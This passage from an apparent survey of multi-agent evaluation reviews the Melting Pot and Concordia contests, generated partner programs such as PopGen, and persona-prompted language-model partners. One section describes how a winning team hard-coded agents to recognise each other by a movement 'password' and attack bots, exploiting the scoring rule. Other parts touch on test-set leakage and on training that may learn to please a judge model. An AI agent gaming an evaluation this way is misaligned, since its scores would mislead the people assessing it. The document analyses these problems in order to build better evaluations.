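The experiments also show that the highest possible score with a given set of partners can be hard to find. Leibo and colleagues trained *exploiters*, which learned directly with the test bots and were meant to give a rough upper limit on the score. In some scenarios the exploiters did worse than the agents under test. Some faced opponents too strong to learn from, and in Clean Up and one of the harvesting games they behaved too selfishly to score well. An evaluator who compares agents with an approximate best response can run into the same problem.

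In the two cooking games, no agent did better than random even with its own training group, so low scores with the bots were not evidence of how well agents cooperate with strangers.

### A contest won with a password

In 2023 several of Melting Pot's designers helped run a public contest that attracted more than 600 participants. Trivedi and colleagues report that the contest used four substrates with 7 to 16 players each. Teams had access to 22 scenarios, and the organisers held back another 51 for the final ranking. They scaled the scores so that anything above 1 beat the best earlier baseline. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation scored above 1.

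The winning entry used no machine learning. The team wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed. The rules also let the team's agents recognise each other. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how this worked in Territory: Rooms, where players earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour. The agents began by turning and firing their paint beams in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they treated it as a bot and tried to attack it when they could reach it.

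This is the same trick as the password player's, except that people wrote it on purpose. It worked because the score counted only the focal agents' returns, so harming a bot did not lower the score and could free up territory. In one recorded game, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario with bots that reciprocate, focal agents lined up to identify each other, started cleaning so that the bots would join in, and then left to eat apples.

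Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially if the teams' policies were hard-coded. They had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and hadn't considered hand-written agents. Holding out the bots could not prevent this exploitation, because an agent can recognise its own side without knowing anything about the bots. A scenario with a single focal agent would have removed the advantage, since that agent would have no teammates to recognise.

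Agapiou and colleagues had already suggested also measuring the bots' returns, as a possible sign of how agents might affect people. After the contest, its organisers reached a similar conclusion and recommended using several measures of welfare. They also regretted ranking teams by an average over all four games, because the top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others.

### What the single score hid

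Trivedi and colleagues also estimated separate abilities for eight of the entries. The overall winner was among the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma game, while a low-scoring entry was the best of the eight in a game about planting berries.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked more closely at cooperation skills. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with the skills they thought it required, using 16 yes-or-no labels such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed three labels that duplicated others and six that didn't go with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, they then estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each remaining label $j$, and a base rate $\rho$ for labels that don't apply. The expected score in a scenario is

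$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario has label $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5. Its expected score is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, in a scenario with none of the seven labels, and $0.9^6 \times 0.5$, or about 0.27, in one that requires only reciprocity. Because the model multiplies the factors, an entry can't fully make up for a missing skill by being good at another.

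The high-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning they did better in scenarios that didn't require the labelled skills. Some lower-scoring entries did better than some higher-scoring ones on reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some of the leading teams had aimed at scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. The winner's hard-coded policy fits that explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that a high base rate could also reflect general competence.

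For most entries, the profiles predicted scores better than the entry's average did, although the predictions were poor for several. The test was fairly easy because Tešić and colleagues averaged the results in blocks of five episodes and set aside a fifth of the blocks, not a fifth of the scenarios. The training data could therefore include other blocks from the same scenarios as the test data. The results don't establish how well the model would predict an entry's score with new bots.

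The profiles also depend on the labels. Teaching and sanctioning always appeared in the same scenarios, so the scores can't separate the two skills. Entries did not differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, perhaps because too few scenarios required these skills.

### The Concordia contest

The organisers' next contest used language models. It ran in 2024 on Concordia, a platform where agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do and a *game master* program decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's five environments.

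| Environment | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to agree on a pub, which may turn out to be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning a day's pay |
| State Formation | Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders and try to satisfy people at home |
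| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |

The organisers based the background strategies on common patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. In the pub game, for example, a stubborn player might insist on its favourite pub no matter how many friends prefer another, though a language model may not reliably keep to such a role. In most populations, the focal agent could gain by cooperating, but the final evaluation also included some where it couldn't, to test whether agents could adapt. Scenarios again came in resident and visitor modes, and the organisers varied the time, place and number of players.

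The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every entry ran on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, so teams competed only on the code around it, such as the prompts and how the agent used memory. This made the comparison between teams fairer, but the scores come from a small 2024 model and don't show what current models can do.

Smith and colleagues scaled each score between the scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, and the average was 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the rational agent. The maximum may be impossible for any agent to reach with an unhelpful partner.

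The final ranking came from a second round, in which the five best entries and the baseline played with one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which come from chess and are based on who does better than whom. The two rounds had different participants, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Agent | First round | Cross-play round |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
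| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The first-round leader came last in cross-play, behind the baseline, and the agent that had placed fourth won. But the first round was nearly a tie. The leader was 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, which on the usual Elo scale means it should do better only about 53% of the time. The leader's last place in cross-play depends on the rating method. Three methods based on voting rank it fourth and the baseline last. All the methods give the same top three, which doesn't include the first-round leader.

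One possible reason is that the first-round leader switched between several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, a tactic that may work better against fixed background strategies than against other teams' agents. The winner looked for common ground between the other players while also considering its own profit.

Two other teams in the Concordia contest tried the Melting Pot winner's approach of building agents that recognised copies of themselves or possible colluders. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the first round.

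Before the contest, the organisers tagged each environment with the skills they expected it to require. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the expected score. Tagging in advance prevented the organisers from choosing tags to fit the results, but the effects of the tags are hard to separate from those of the environments. Persuasion applies to every environment except Haggling, and convention following only to Reality Show. A drop attributed to persuasion could therefore come from anything else that makes Haggling easier. With only 14 held-out scenarios, the data can do little to separate these explanations.

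### What being held out secures

Several Concordia participants reported that their agents did much better in the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been overfitted to the scenarios their makers could see. Held-out scenarios help expose this if they differ enough from the public ones. In the Melting Pot contest, the 51 held-out scenarios came from the same distribution as the 22 public ones and varied details such as the number of bots and the mix of types. Trivedi and colleagues later concluded that the two sets were more alike than they had expected.

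For ten days before the final evaluation, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and adjust their agents. They had no access to the bots themselves, but they could keep whichever changes raised their scores, so nearly a quarter of the final test was no longer entirely new.

Publishing the bots creates a bigger risk, because anyone can then train with them. Agapiou and colleagues allow any training method as long as researchers don't "cheat by training their agents on the test set", which an outsider may be unable to verify. One contest team trained with published bots and found no significant benefit, but technical difficulties had slowed the training, so this is weak evidence that leaks are harmless. The 2021 exploiters are better evidence that leaks can matter. In Capture the Flag and eight-player rock-paper-scissors, they trained with the test bots and scored far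 above agents that hadn't. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy score should keep some bots private and replace them once they have been used to guide development.

A suite also covers fewer behaviours than it has scenarios. Going by the descriptions in the appendix, the 22 public scenarios contain about 16 kinds of bot, or about 11 if variants of the same rule count once. Five of the nine Clean Up scenarios use some kind of reciprocator, and three of those use the "suspicious" kind in different numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma game, three of the six scenarios use bots that permanently stop cooperating after one, two or three defections, so if all six count equally, half the score depends on how an agent deals with such bots.

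Keeping bots secret doesn't add behaviours that the designers left out. The organisers list reciprocity among the behaviours that Territory: Rooms might bring out, but the bots in its four public scenarios either attack or do nothing. None leaves a neighbour's walls alone only as long as the neighbour does the same.

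## Can language models write varied partners as programs?

A language model can suggest behaviours that a designer didn't think of and write the code for each one. Differences between plans are easier for people to state in words than to define through movements. For example, "only carries onions" and "waits at the pot, then serves" are clearly different plans. A description can also leave out differences that don't matter, such as the routes that the cooks walk in Sarkar and colleagues' work.

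### From a description to a program

The system in *PopGen* works in two stages. In the first, it gives a language model a description of the game and asks for styles of play in batches of five, each with an estimated probability. Asking for probabilities is a known way to get less typical answers. The system collects about twice as many candidates as it needs, then has the model merge duplicates and keep the best.

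The second stage turns each description into a partner.

1. A language model writes a Python function that chooses an action from what the partner observes.
2. The function plays with a fixed scripted partner from several starting positions.
3. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, gets the record and screenshots of each game and decides whether the play matches the description.
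4. If too few games match, another model, the *advisor*, diagnoses the problem, and the first model revises the code.
5. After at most five attempts, the system keeps the version with the most matches.

In one foraging example, the first model used the advisor's notes to correct a mix-up between north and south and to make the agent keep the same target for three steps, so it stopped wavering. PopGen prompts for a style of play, whether or not it wins many points, while Hennes and colleagues asked for the best response to the existing pool.

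An earlier system, *SemDiv*, also starts from descriptions. In *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes one new description at a time and turns it into a reward function, which is used to train a teammate by reinforcement learning. SemDiv checks that the teammate is meaningful, new and true to its description before the focal agent learns a policy for working with it. When the focal agent meets an unfamiliar teammate, it reasons in language to pick the most suitable of these policies. Li and colleagues tested SemDiv in four environments with five unfamiliar teammates each, and report that it found behaviours the older methods couldn't reach.

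### Variety and quality of the descriptions

*Semantic diversity* is variety in what the descriptions mean. To measure it, PopGen uses an embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $e_k$ is the list for description $k$, scaled to length 1, the diversity of $K$ descriptions is their average distance from one another:

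$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1 - e_k\cdot e_\ell)}$$

Two identical texts have a distance of 0, and two texts whose lists have a dot product of 0 have a distance of about 1.41.

A set of nonsense texts could also score well on this measure, so a language model grades each description from 0 to 5 on three criteria and adds up the grades. *Realism* is whether a real player could plausibly play this way, *relevance* is whether the behaviour fits the game, and *specificity* is whether the text identifies a recognisable style. The table shows the results for sets of 30 descriptions.

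| How the model wrote the descriptions | Diversity | Quality (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 0.446 | 14.45 |
| In batches, with probabilities | 0.726 | 12.03 |
| PopGen | 0.728 | 12.74 |

PopGen scored 30% higher on diversity and 6% lower on quality than writing descriptions in sequence, as SemDiv does.

Both measures apply only to the text. If two programs fail to follow their descriptions and both wander around the kitchen, the diversity score doesn't change. Embeddings may also place "always waits at the pot" close to "never waits at the pot", although the two cooks make opposite demands on a partner.

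The realism grade also favours ordinary partners because it gives full marks to styles that many players would arrive at independently. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from twice to four times what they needed, diversity fell slightly. They suspect that the merging step had more chances to drop unusual behaviours in favour of safe ones. Evaluators looking for failures should therefore read the rejected descriptions too.

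### Do the programs match their descriptions?

A partner's *adherence* is the share of games in which its play matches its description. *PopGen* compares three ways of turning the same descriptions into partners, and measures adherence from ten starting positions not used in the revisions.

| Partner | Foraging | Rendezvous | Predator-prey | Overcooked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
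| Network trained on a generated reward | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Language model choosing every move | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The second row uses SemDiv's approach, though not the complete system. A trained network can earn a high reward without behaving as described, whereas code specifies the decisions directly. Writing a program was also much faster, taking about 8 seconds compared with 48 minutes to train a network. A game took about 10 seconds with a program and 110 seconds with a language model choosing every move.

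Even so, about a third of the programs' games didn't match. An average of 0.66 could mean that every program fails to match in a third of its games, or that a third of the programs never match. An evaluator might tolerate the first problem but would have to discard programs that never match, so adherence needs to be reported for each program.

Revision also helped less on new starting positions. Between the first attempt and the best one, adherence rose from 0.57 to 0.80 on the positions used for revision, but only from 0.57 to 0.66 on the ten new ones, so less than half of the gain carried over. Picking the best of five attempts partly selects for luck with particular starting positions.

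The judge's instructions are also lenient: in rare cases, it may accept a game in which the agent clearly tried but the teammate or the environment hindered it. This is reasonable for judging intent, but a partner accepted this way may not place the intended demand on a focal agent.

### Training with the programs

The researchers trained agents with pools of four PopGen programs and tested them with four scripted partners per game. They had specified these test partners in advance without using language models. The comparison pools came from self-play, fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi. The table shows each agent's average reward over all four test partners and its reward with its worst partner.

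| | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 120.9 |
| Average, best other pool | 1.56 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 86.3 |
| Worst partner, PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Worst partner, best other pool | 1.40 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 11.2 |

PopGen clearly leads in average reward in foraging and predator-prey, but its results overlap with CoMeDi's in the other two games. The worst-partner score in Overcooked is especially unstable, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five training runs. For rewards that can't be negative, this means at least one run scored above 80 and the other four averaged less than 20. CoMeDi's agents also did better with the two Overcooked partners that serve soup but never fetch onions, averaging 141 and 112, while PopGen's averaged 53 with each.

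The choice of test partners probably helped PopGen, because each test partner follows a plan that can be described in a sentence, and PopGen generates the same kind of partner. The language models never saw the test descriptions, but a model asked for ways to play Overcooked will easily come up with similar ones.

### How the self-play pools collapsed

In Overcooked, the self-play pools had almost no variety in roles. The researchers paired each of 20 self-play agents with a copy of itself and counted the kitchen tasks they completed. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the total, and no pair served any soup. Fictitious co-play had the same problem, because its earlier checkpoints followed the same plan with less skill.

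An agent that trains with partners who carry onions doesn't need to carry them itself. The agents trained on these two pools never put an onion in the pot with any test partner. With the two partners who only serve, neither cook made soup, so the team scored zero. The agents trained with PopGen's programs loaded about five onions per episode with these two partners, and switched to serving when their partner loaded and started the pot.

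This is good evidence that missing roles in a pool can leave gaps in an agent's skills, but it doesn't show that self-play always produces such pools. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, while the *PopGen* agents didn't deliver a single soup. The *PopGen* version of the game rewards every subtask, so a pair can earn points without finishing a dish, which may be why the agents stopped at loading pots.

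The rendezvous game, with its four equally good landmarks, is less clearly a case of collapse. Pools of four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of the five pools all four agents preferred the same one. If each agent settled on a landmark at random, the expected number would be

$$4\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4\right) \approx 2.7$$

The average is therefore about what chance would produce, and a larger pool would be likely to cover all four landmarks.

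### How many behaviours are enough?

To see how much each extra behaviour helped, the researchers trained Overcooked agents with one to eight different PopGen programs. Every pool had eight members, so pools with fewer than eight programs included copies. Diversity rose from 0 with one behaviour to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. With one or two behaviours, every agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-partner reward rose to as much as 39 on average. Adding the fourth behaviour raised the average reward by 34%, and further behaviours added little.

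Diversity could have levelled off even if the model was still producing new behaviours. Suppose the distance between any two different behaviours is 1. In a pool of eight programs split evenly among the behaviours, the average distance is 0.57 with two behaviours, 0.86 with four and 1 with eight. Most of the increase comes early, even though the eighth behaviour is as new as the second. If copies are left out, the average is 1 for any pool of two or more behaviours.

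The levelling off in reward is better evidence, but it depends on the four test partners. Two of them only serve, so they both need someone else to load and start the pot, and PopGen's agents performed almost identically with each. So a pool that prepares an agent to respond in two or three ways is enough for this test. A test pool may need far more than four behaviours, even in the same kitchen.

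The other two test partners are more informative as a pair. Both load onions, but only one starts the pot. PopGen's agents averaged 341 with the cook who starts the pot and 36 with the one who doesn't, so they were good at serving but often failed to start the cooking. An evaluator could ask a language model for more pairs whose descriptions differ in a single step.

### Conventions hidden in the code

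A description may leave out something the program relies on. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write programs for small cooperative games. The programs did worse when paired with independently written ones, even if the same model wrote both.

In one game, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Strangers haven't agreed on what the light means, so their best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net 5 points. Many of the programs used the light anyway. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so turning the light on meant a cat. Others treated off and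 on as 0 and 1, so leaving it off meant a cat.

The models had been prompted to write programs that would work with independently written partners. Adding an explicit rule against arbitrary conventions helped in this game and one other, but not in the rest. PopGen's revision loop might also miss such a convention, since every program plays practice games with one scripted partner and may just suit that partner's behaviour.

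An evaluator can use these conventions deliberately, for example by building a pool with one Bob who takes the light to mean a cat and another who takes it to mean a dog. An Alice who always signals in the same way earns 10 points with one and loses 10 with the other, for an average of 0, while an Alice who removes the wall earns 5 with both.

### Making the programs into test partners

The PopGen and SemDiv experiments used generated partners to train agents. To use such partners in a test, a designer would first have to establish what each one does, without relying on the models that made it. In *PopGen*, Gemini models wrote the descriptions and code, judged the games, graded the descriptions and produced the embeddings. If these models make the same mistake about the game, the scores may not reveal it. People could check a sample of the games, and a model from another developer could judge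 the rest.

Some behaviours don't need a judge, because the evaluator can count them. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) does this for 75 model-written prisoner's dilemma strategies, 25 each for aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. In a tournament, the aggressive strategies defected more, but the cooperative and neutral ones behaved much alike, usually cooperating first and then playing roughly like tit for tat. If a pool gave the three labels equal weight, two thirds of it would therefore behave in nearly the same way. In a kitchen game, the evaluator could count onions loaded and soups served. Pairing each partner's best response with the other partners would then show which programs test the same skill.

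The acceptance test should use new starting positions, and it can be strict because programs are so easy to generate. Requiring ten matches out of ten would admit only about 2% of programs whose true adherence is 0.66. It would also reject about two thirds of those whose true adherence is 0.9, but the evaluator can generate more. The accepted programs should then stay fixed, since another run of the generator may produce a different pool.

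Whether to repair faulty strategies depends on what the pool is for. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes 9,216 strategies that models from three developers wrote for social dilemmas, first in words and then in Python. The researchers kept code with mistaken logic as long as it ran, because they wanted to study what the models produce. Evaluators who expect a focal agent to meet model-written programs should keep the mistakes for the same reason, but they should correct them if they want, for example, a partner that reliably forgives after two defections. The study also extends the approach to games where players' interests conflict, by asking for strategies that favour either the individual or the group. By contrast, all four games in the *PopGen* experiments give both players the same reward, so a partner gains nothing by exploiting the focal agent.

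No people played with the PopGen agents, and the researchers say a human study is still needed. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) starts with a human study of a kitchen game. It measures how teams differ, for example in how evenly they share the work, and then searches for instructions that make language-model agents vary in the same ways. An evaluator could compare a pool of programs with the same human data to see whether the pool includes the uneven divisions of work found in human teams.

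## Does persona prompting change how language-model partners act?

A language model can also play the partner, choosing each move. In *persona prompting*, the evaluator describes a character in the model's instructions and asks the model to act it out. Such partners can bargain, promise and apologise, which scripts can't do, and a new one takes only a few sentences to write. But the model may adopt the character's tone without changing how it plays. In the PopGen experiments, language models that chose every move matched their descriptions less often than programs did.

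### The parts of a persona-driven partner

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, built partners for a prisoner's dilemma with conversation. In each round both players say something, then choose at the same moment to split (cooperate) or steal (defect). The payoffs are the same as in Axelrod's tournaments. Each partner has four parts:

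1. A language model $M$, in this case one of four small open models.
2. A persona $P$, with a name, an age and a short biography. Tiago, for example, is a 23-year-old engineering student who thinks coldly and does whatever benefits him most.
3. The rules of the game $G$, including the language to speak.
4. A memory $h_t$ of everything both players have said, chosen and earned up to round $t$.

The partner's move $a_t$ depends on all four:

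$$a_t \sim \pi_M(\,\cdot \mid P, G, h_t)$$

The same biography can therefore produce a different partner with another model or another description of the game.

A persona can change a partner's wording, its stated attitudes and its actions. Another of the 20 characters, Hugo, had a harsh upbringing and retaliates if betrayed. A model playing Hugo might sound bitter, might tell a questioner that traitors deserve punishment, and might steal after its co-player steals. It could easily do the first two without stealing back, in which case it would not be a retaliator. Wording and attitudes still matter in games with conversation, because they can persuade the focal agent.

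### Personas in Split or Steal

Leon and colleagues ran each of the 20 personas on all four models at two temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. That gave 160 sessions of 15 rounds, all in European Portuguese. The co-player was always GPT-4.1 mini, which was told to chat naturally but not when to split or steal.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Personas had some effect. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, while self-interested and analytical ones more often stole from a co-player who split. But mutual splitting was the most common outcome in every group, and the analytical group had only two characters. The choice of model had a clearer effect. Phi4 and Ministral 3 3B split in every round of most sessions, so most of the variety came from the two Gemma models.

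The set-up also hides differences that the personas may have produced. If the co-player never steals, Hugo has nothing to retaliate against, so he splits for 15 rounds, just like the forgiving Beatriz. A co-player that steals at set times would show how they differ. Leon and colleagues similarly recommend giving the co-player a few fixed decision policies in future runs.

Their method of naming strategies can mislead too. It checks for grim trigger before tit for tat, so a player that splits until its co-player steals in round 14, and responds by stealing in round 15, counts as grim trigger even though tit for tat would have made the same moves. Reporting a cooperation rate for each outcome, as Payne and Alloui-Cros do, avoids this problem.

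### When the story matters more than the persona

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) compared the influence of the persona with that of the cover story. They built three text games in which a player investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. All three have four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The ten personas describe learning styles, such as methodical or sociable. With each persona, each of three models played seven cases per game three times, for 1,890 sessions in total.

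To compare the two influences, they calculated the share of the variation in behaviour that each one explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g - \bar x)^2}{\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_k$ is, for example, the proportion of talking among the actions in result $k$, $\bar x$ is the overall average, and $\bar x_g$ is the average of the $n_g$ results with story $g$ (or with persona $g$). For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona. GPT-4o spent 29% of its actions talking in the disease game and 6% in the computer game. In the disease game, two of the three models were less successful when they talked more, so these habits weren't simply good play.

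Personas mattered within a single story. In the disease game, success rates with Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the effects didn't carry over between games. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them correctly 10.4% of the time in another, where chance was 10%.

The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which personas and stories the researchers picked. All ten characters want to solve the case, and a set that included a character who refuses to speak would have explained more of the variation. The games also have no co-players with their own interests, so the ratio may be quite different in a social dilemma. Still, an evaluator who has measured a persona in a bare payoff table should measure it again after turning the game into a salary negotiation.

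Direct orders reduced the problem but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type. The share of that type rose in eight of nine combinations of order and story, but still varied between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points.

### Naming concrete actions

The personas that carried over best from one game to another tended to be clearly linked to an action. To test whether the wording was responsible, Wang and colleagues took a persona who prefers "conversation and discussion" and rewrote it in abstract terms, such as valuing "collaborative epistemic exchange". For each version, they measured how the persona's behavior differed from the average persona's in each game, and correlated these differences between games. The correlation fell from 0.22 with the original wording to 0.01 with the abstract wording.

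The abstract rewrite reduced the persona's consistency by 95%, but from a low starting point. Randomly shuffling the persona labels gave correlations above 0.33 in 5% of shuffles, so even the original persona's consistency could have been luck. The abstract version is also full of jargon, which may account for some of the drop. A second rewrite gives better evidence. The consistency of a persona who examines every resource once fell from 0.86 to 0.37 when its concrete wording was removed.

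The number of action words didn't reliably predict which personas would carry over, so an evaluator can't rely on that count alone. The personas that were most consistent on one model often weren't on another.

An automated search for realistic customers also ended up with concrete instructions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) concerns language models that play customers in tests of service agents. The search began with general traits, such as terseness and scepticism, and arrived at instructions such as leaving the order number out of the first message and answering only one requested item at a time. Annotators who read retail conversations judged 80.4% of these customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of the default simulated customers. The search changed other things too, so the gain isn't all due to concreteness. But a service agent has to deal with a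 missing order number, whereas it may not need to do anything new in response to a sceptical tone.

### Questionnaires that set decision rules

Another approach is to turn the persona into explicit rules before play starts. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) did this in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* for PERIL, a game of world conquest similar to Risk. The language model sets weights for rules such as attacking when one has at least twice as many units. A program, rather than the language model, then picks moves at random, favouring those with higher weights.

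They compared two ways of getting the weights from 50 personas. In the direct method, the model states a weight for each rule. In the questionnaire method, it responds in character to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions". A fixed key that the model doesn't see converts each answer into points for some rules and against their opposites.

A language model rated each persona on several traits beforehand. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the personas' skill in two tournaments per method, with GPT-4 setting the weights.

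| Trait | Questionnaire | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinker | 0.49 and 0.40 | 0.08 and 0.05 |
| Military experience | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.12 and 0.03 |
| Risk taker | 0.14 and 0.07 | 0.09 and 0.02 |

With the questionnaire, the personas that came first and last in one tournament were a geopolitical strategist and a laughing child. With the direct method, the persona barely helped predict who would win. The questionnaire's advantage was less consistent with some other models, especially Llama 3 8B.

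These correlations measure winning, not whether a persona plays in character. A reckless persona that plays cautiously might win as often as one that attacks recklessly. The questionnaire rankings were also less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two tournaments against 0.52 for the direct method, which Licato and colleagues find hard to explain. For an evaluator, the questionnaire method's main advantage is that anyone can inspect the weights before the game, and its main drawback is that each game needs a new key.

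### Curated lists of reactions

Characters with varied biographies can still all behave like helpful assistants. In *PersonaWeaver*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) generated 1,000 characters with each of several methods on each of three models. Characters from the existing methods had different jobs and hobbies but overwhelmingly agreed with conventional moral statements and answered personal questions directly. They did this from the first reply. Asking the model for a broad range of morals and manners made the descriptions more explicit, but most answers were still agreeable.

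PersonaWeaver draws one of eight moral positions and one of eight reactions at random from human-curated lists, and the model supplies only the details of the setting. The moral positions range from protecting others to cheating whenever it pays. The reactions include refusal, deflection, hostility and commenting on being asked.

The resulting answers were much more varied, but how closely they followed the assigned reaction depended on the model. According to a judge model, GPT-4o clearly followed each reaction in at least 87% of replies, and Qwen 3.5 in at least 91%. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 30.6% of replies for deflection and 13.3% for commenting on the question. Evaluators who change models therefore need to recheck their list of reactions. Qraitem and colleagues tested only opinions and replies, not actions, so a character that approves of cheating might still split every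 time.

### Training against drift

A language model shows *persona drift* when it departs from its assigned character during a conversation. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may become cheerful after a few kind words. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A judge model checked whether each line fitted the persona, whether it contradicted earlier lines, and whether the dialogue still implied the right answers to questions about the character.

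The first two checks can give very different results. In open-ended conversation, Llama 8B scored 0.99 for consistency with its earlier lines but only 0.62 for consistency with its persona, even though the prompts included reminders to stay in character.

Reinforcement learning with the judge's verdict as the reward improved consistency with the persona by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. The gains persisted in longer conversations. Part of the improvement may come from learning to score well with the judge, since the same kind of verdict served as both the reward and the main measure, but human ratings of a small sample were consistent with the gains.

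Training of this kind could make some test partners less useful, because a judge that rewards a consistent manner might mark grim trigger's switch to defection after a betrayal as drift. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. For a game, the reward should depend on whether the partner follows its rule, including any change in behaviour the rule requires.

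### Searching for a whole set of personas

These methods make individual personas more reliable, but a pool also needs personas that differ from one another. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to search for programs that write varied sets of personas. The sets are meant to cover every attitude people might hold, including rare ones, but not to match how common each attitude is. They are therefore better suited to finding failures than to estimating typical performance.

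A generator receives a short description of a situation and the attitudes that should vary. It assigns each of 25 characters a position on those attitudes, then writes each character's description separately. The characters answer a questionnaire, the system measures how widely their answers are spread, and a language model revises the generator's code. On ten questionnaires not used in this search, the best generator scored 0.82 for coverage. Characters from a dataset based on US demographics scored 0.73, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximise diversity scored 0.65.

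Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 characters with 1,000 real people on a standard personality test. The evolved characters covered 62.9% of the human range, against 51.5% for the demographic dataset, and 98% of them fell within that range. So the method produces sets of characters with a range of attitudes, at least as questionnaires measure them.

It isn't known whether the characters would act on these attitudes in a game. Their memory was wiped before each question, so the scores also don't show whether they would stay consistent. In a small test involving a car crash, characters from the older generators stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved characters got angry. This is encouraging, but the test only showed a difference in what the characters said.

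*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is closer to what a test pool needs because its search scores complete conversations. It compares simulated customers with real ones on 19 measurements, such as message length and how early the customer gives identifying information. In the retail test, coverage was 0.60 for the evolved personas, 0.61 for small groups of real people, and 0.10 for personas from a single prompt. An evaluator could use the same kind of search for a social dilemma by scoring cooperation and retaliation instead.

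### From personas to test partners

To build a pool from personas, an evaluator can proceed as follows.

1. Write each persona as a character plus what it does in the terms of the game, such as stealing in the round after its co-player steals. Add a partner with no persona for comparison.
2. Have each partner play long matches with a script that splits or steals at random, so that even a forgiving partner meets betrayal. Record how often it splits after each outcome.
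3. Drop or rewrite personas whose rates coincide. With 100 observations per rate, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two personas could be due to chance.
4. Repeat the measurements with the story, language and model that the real test will use.
5. Check for drift in matches at least as long as those in the test.
6. Fix the model version, prompts and settings before testing any focal agent.

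Suppose the second step gives these rates of splitting.

| Partner | After the script splits | After the script steals |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 97% | 90% |
| Trusting | 98% | 94% |
| Selfish | 95% | 88% |
| Vengeful | 96% | 12% |

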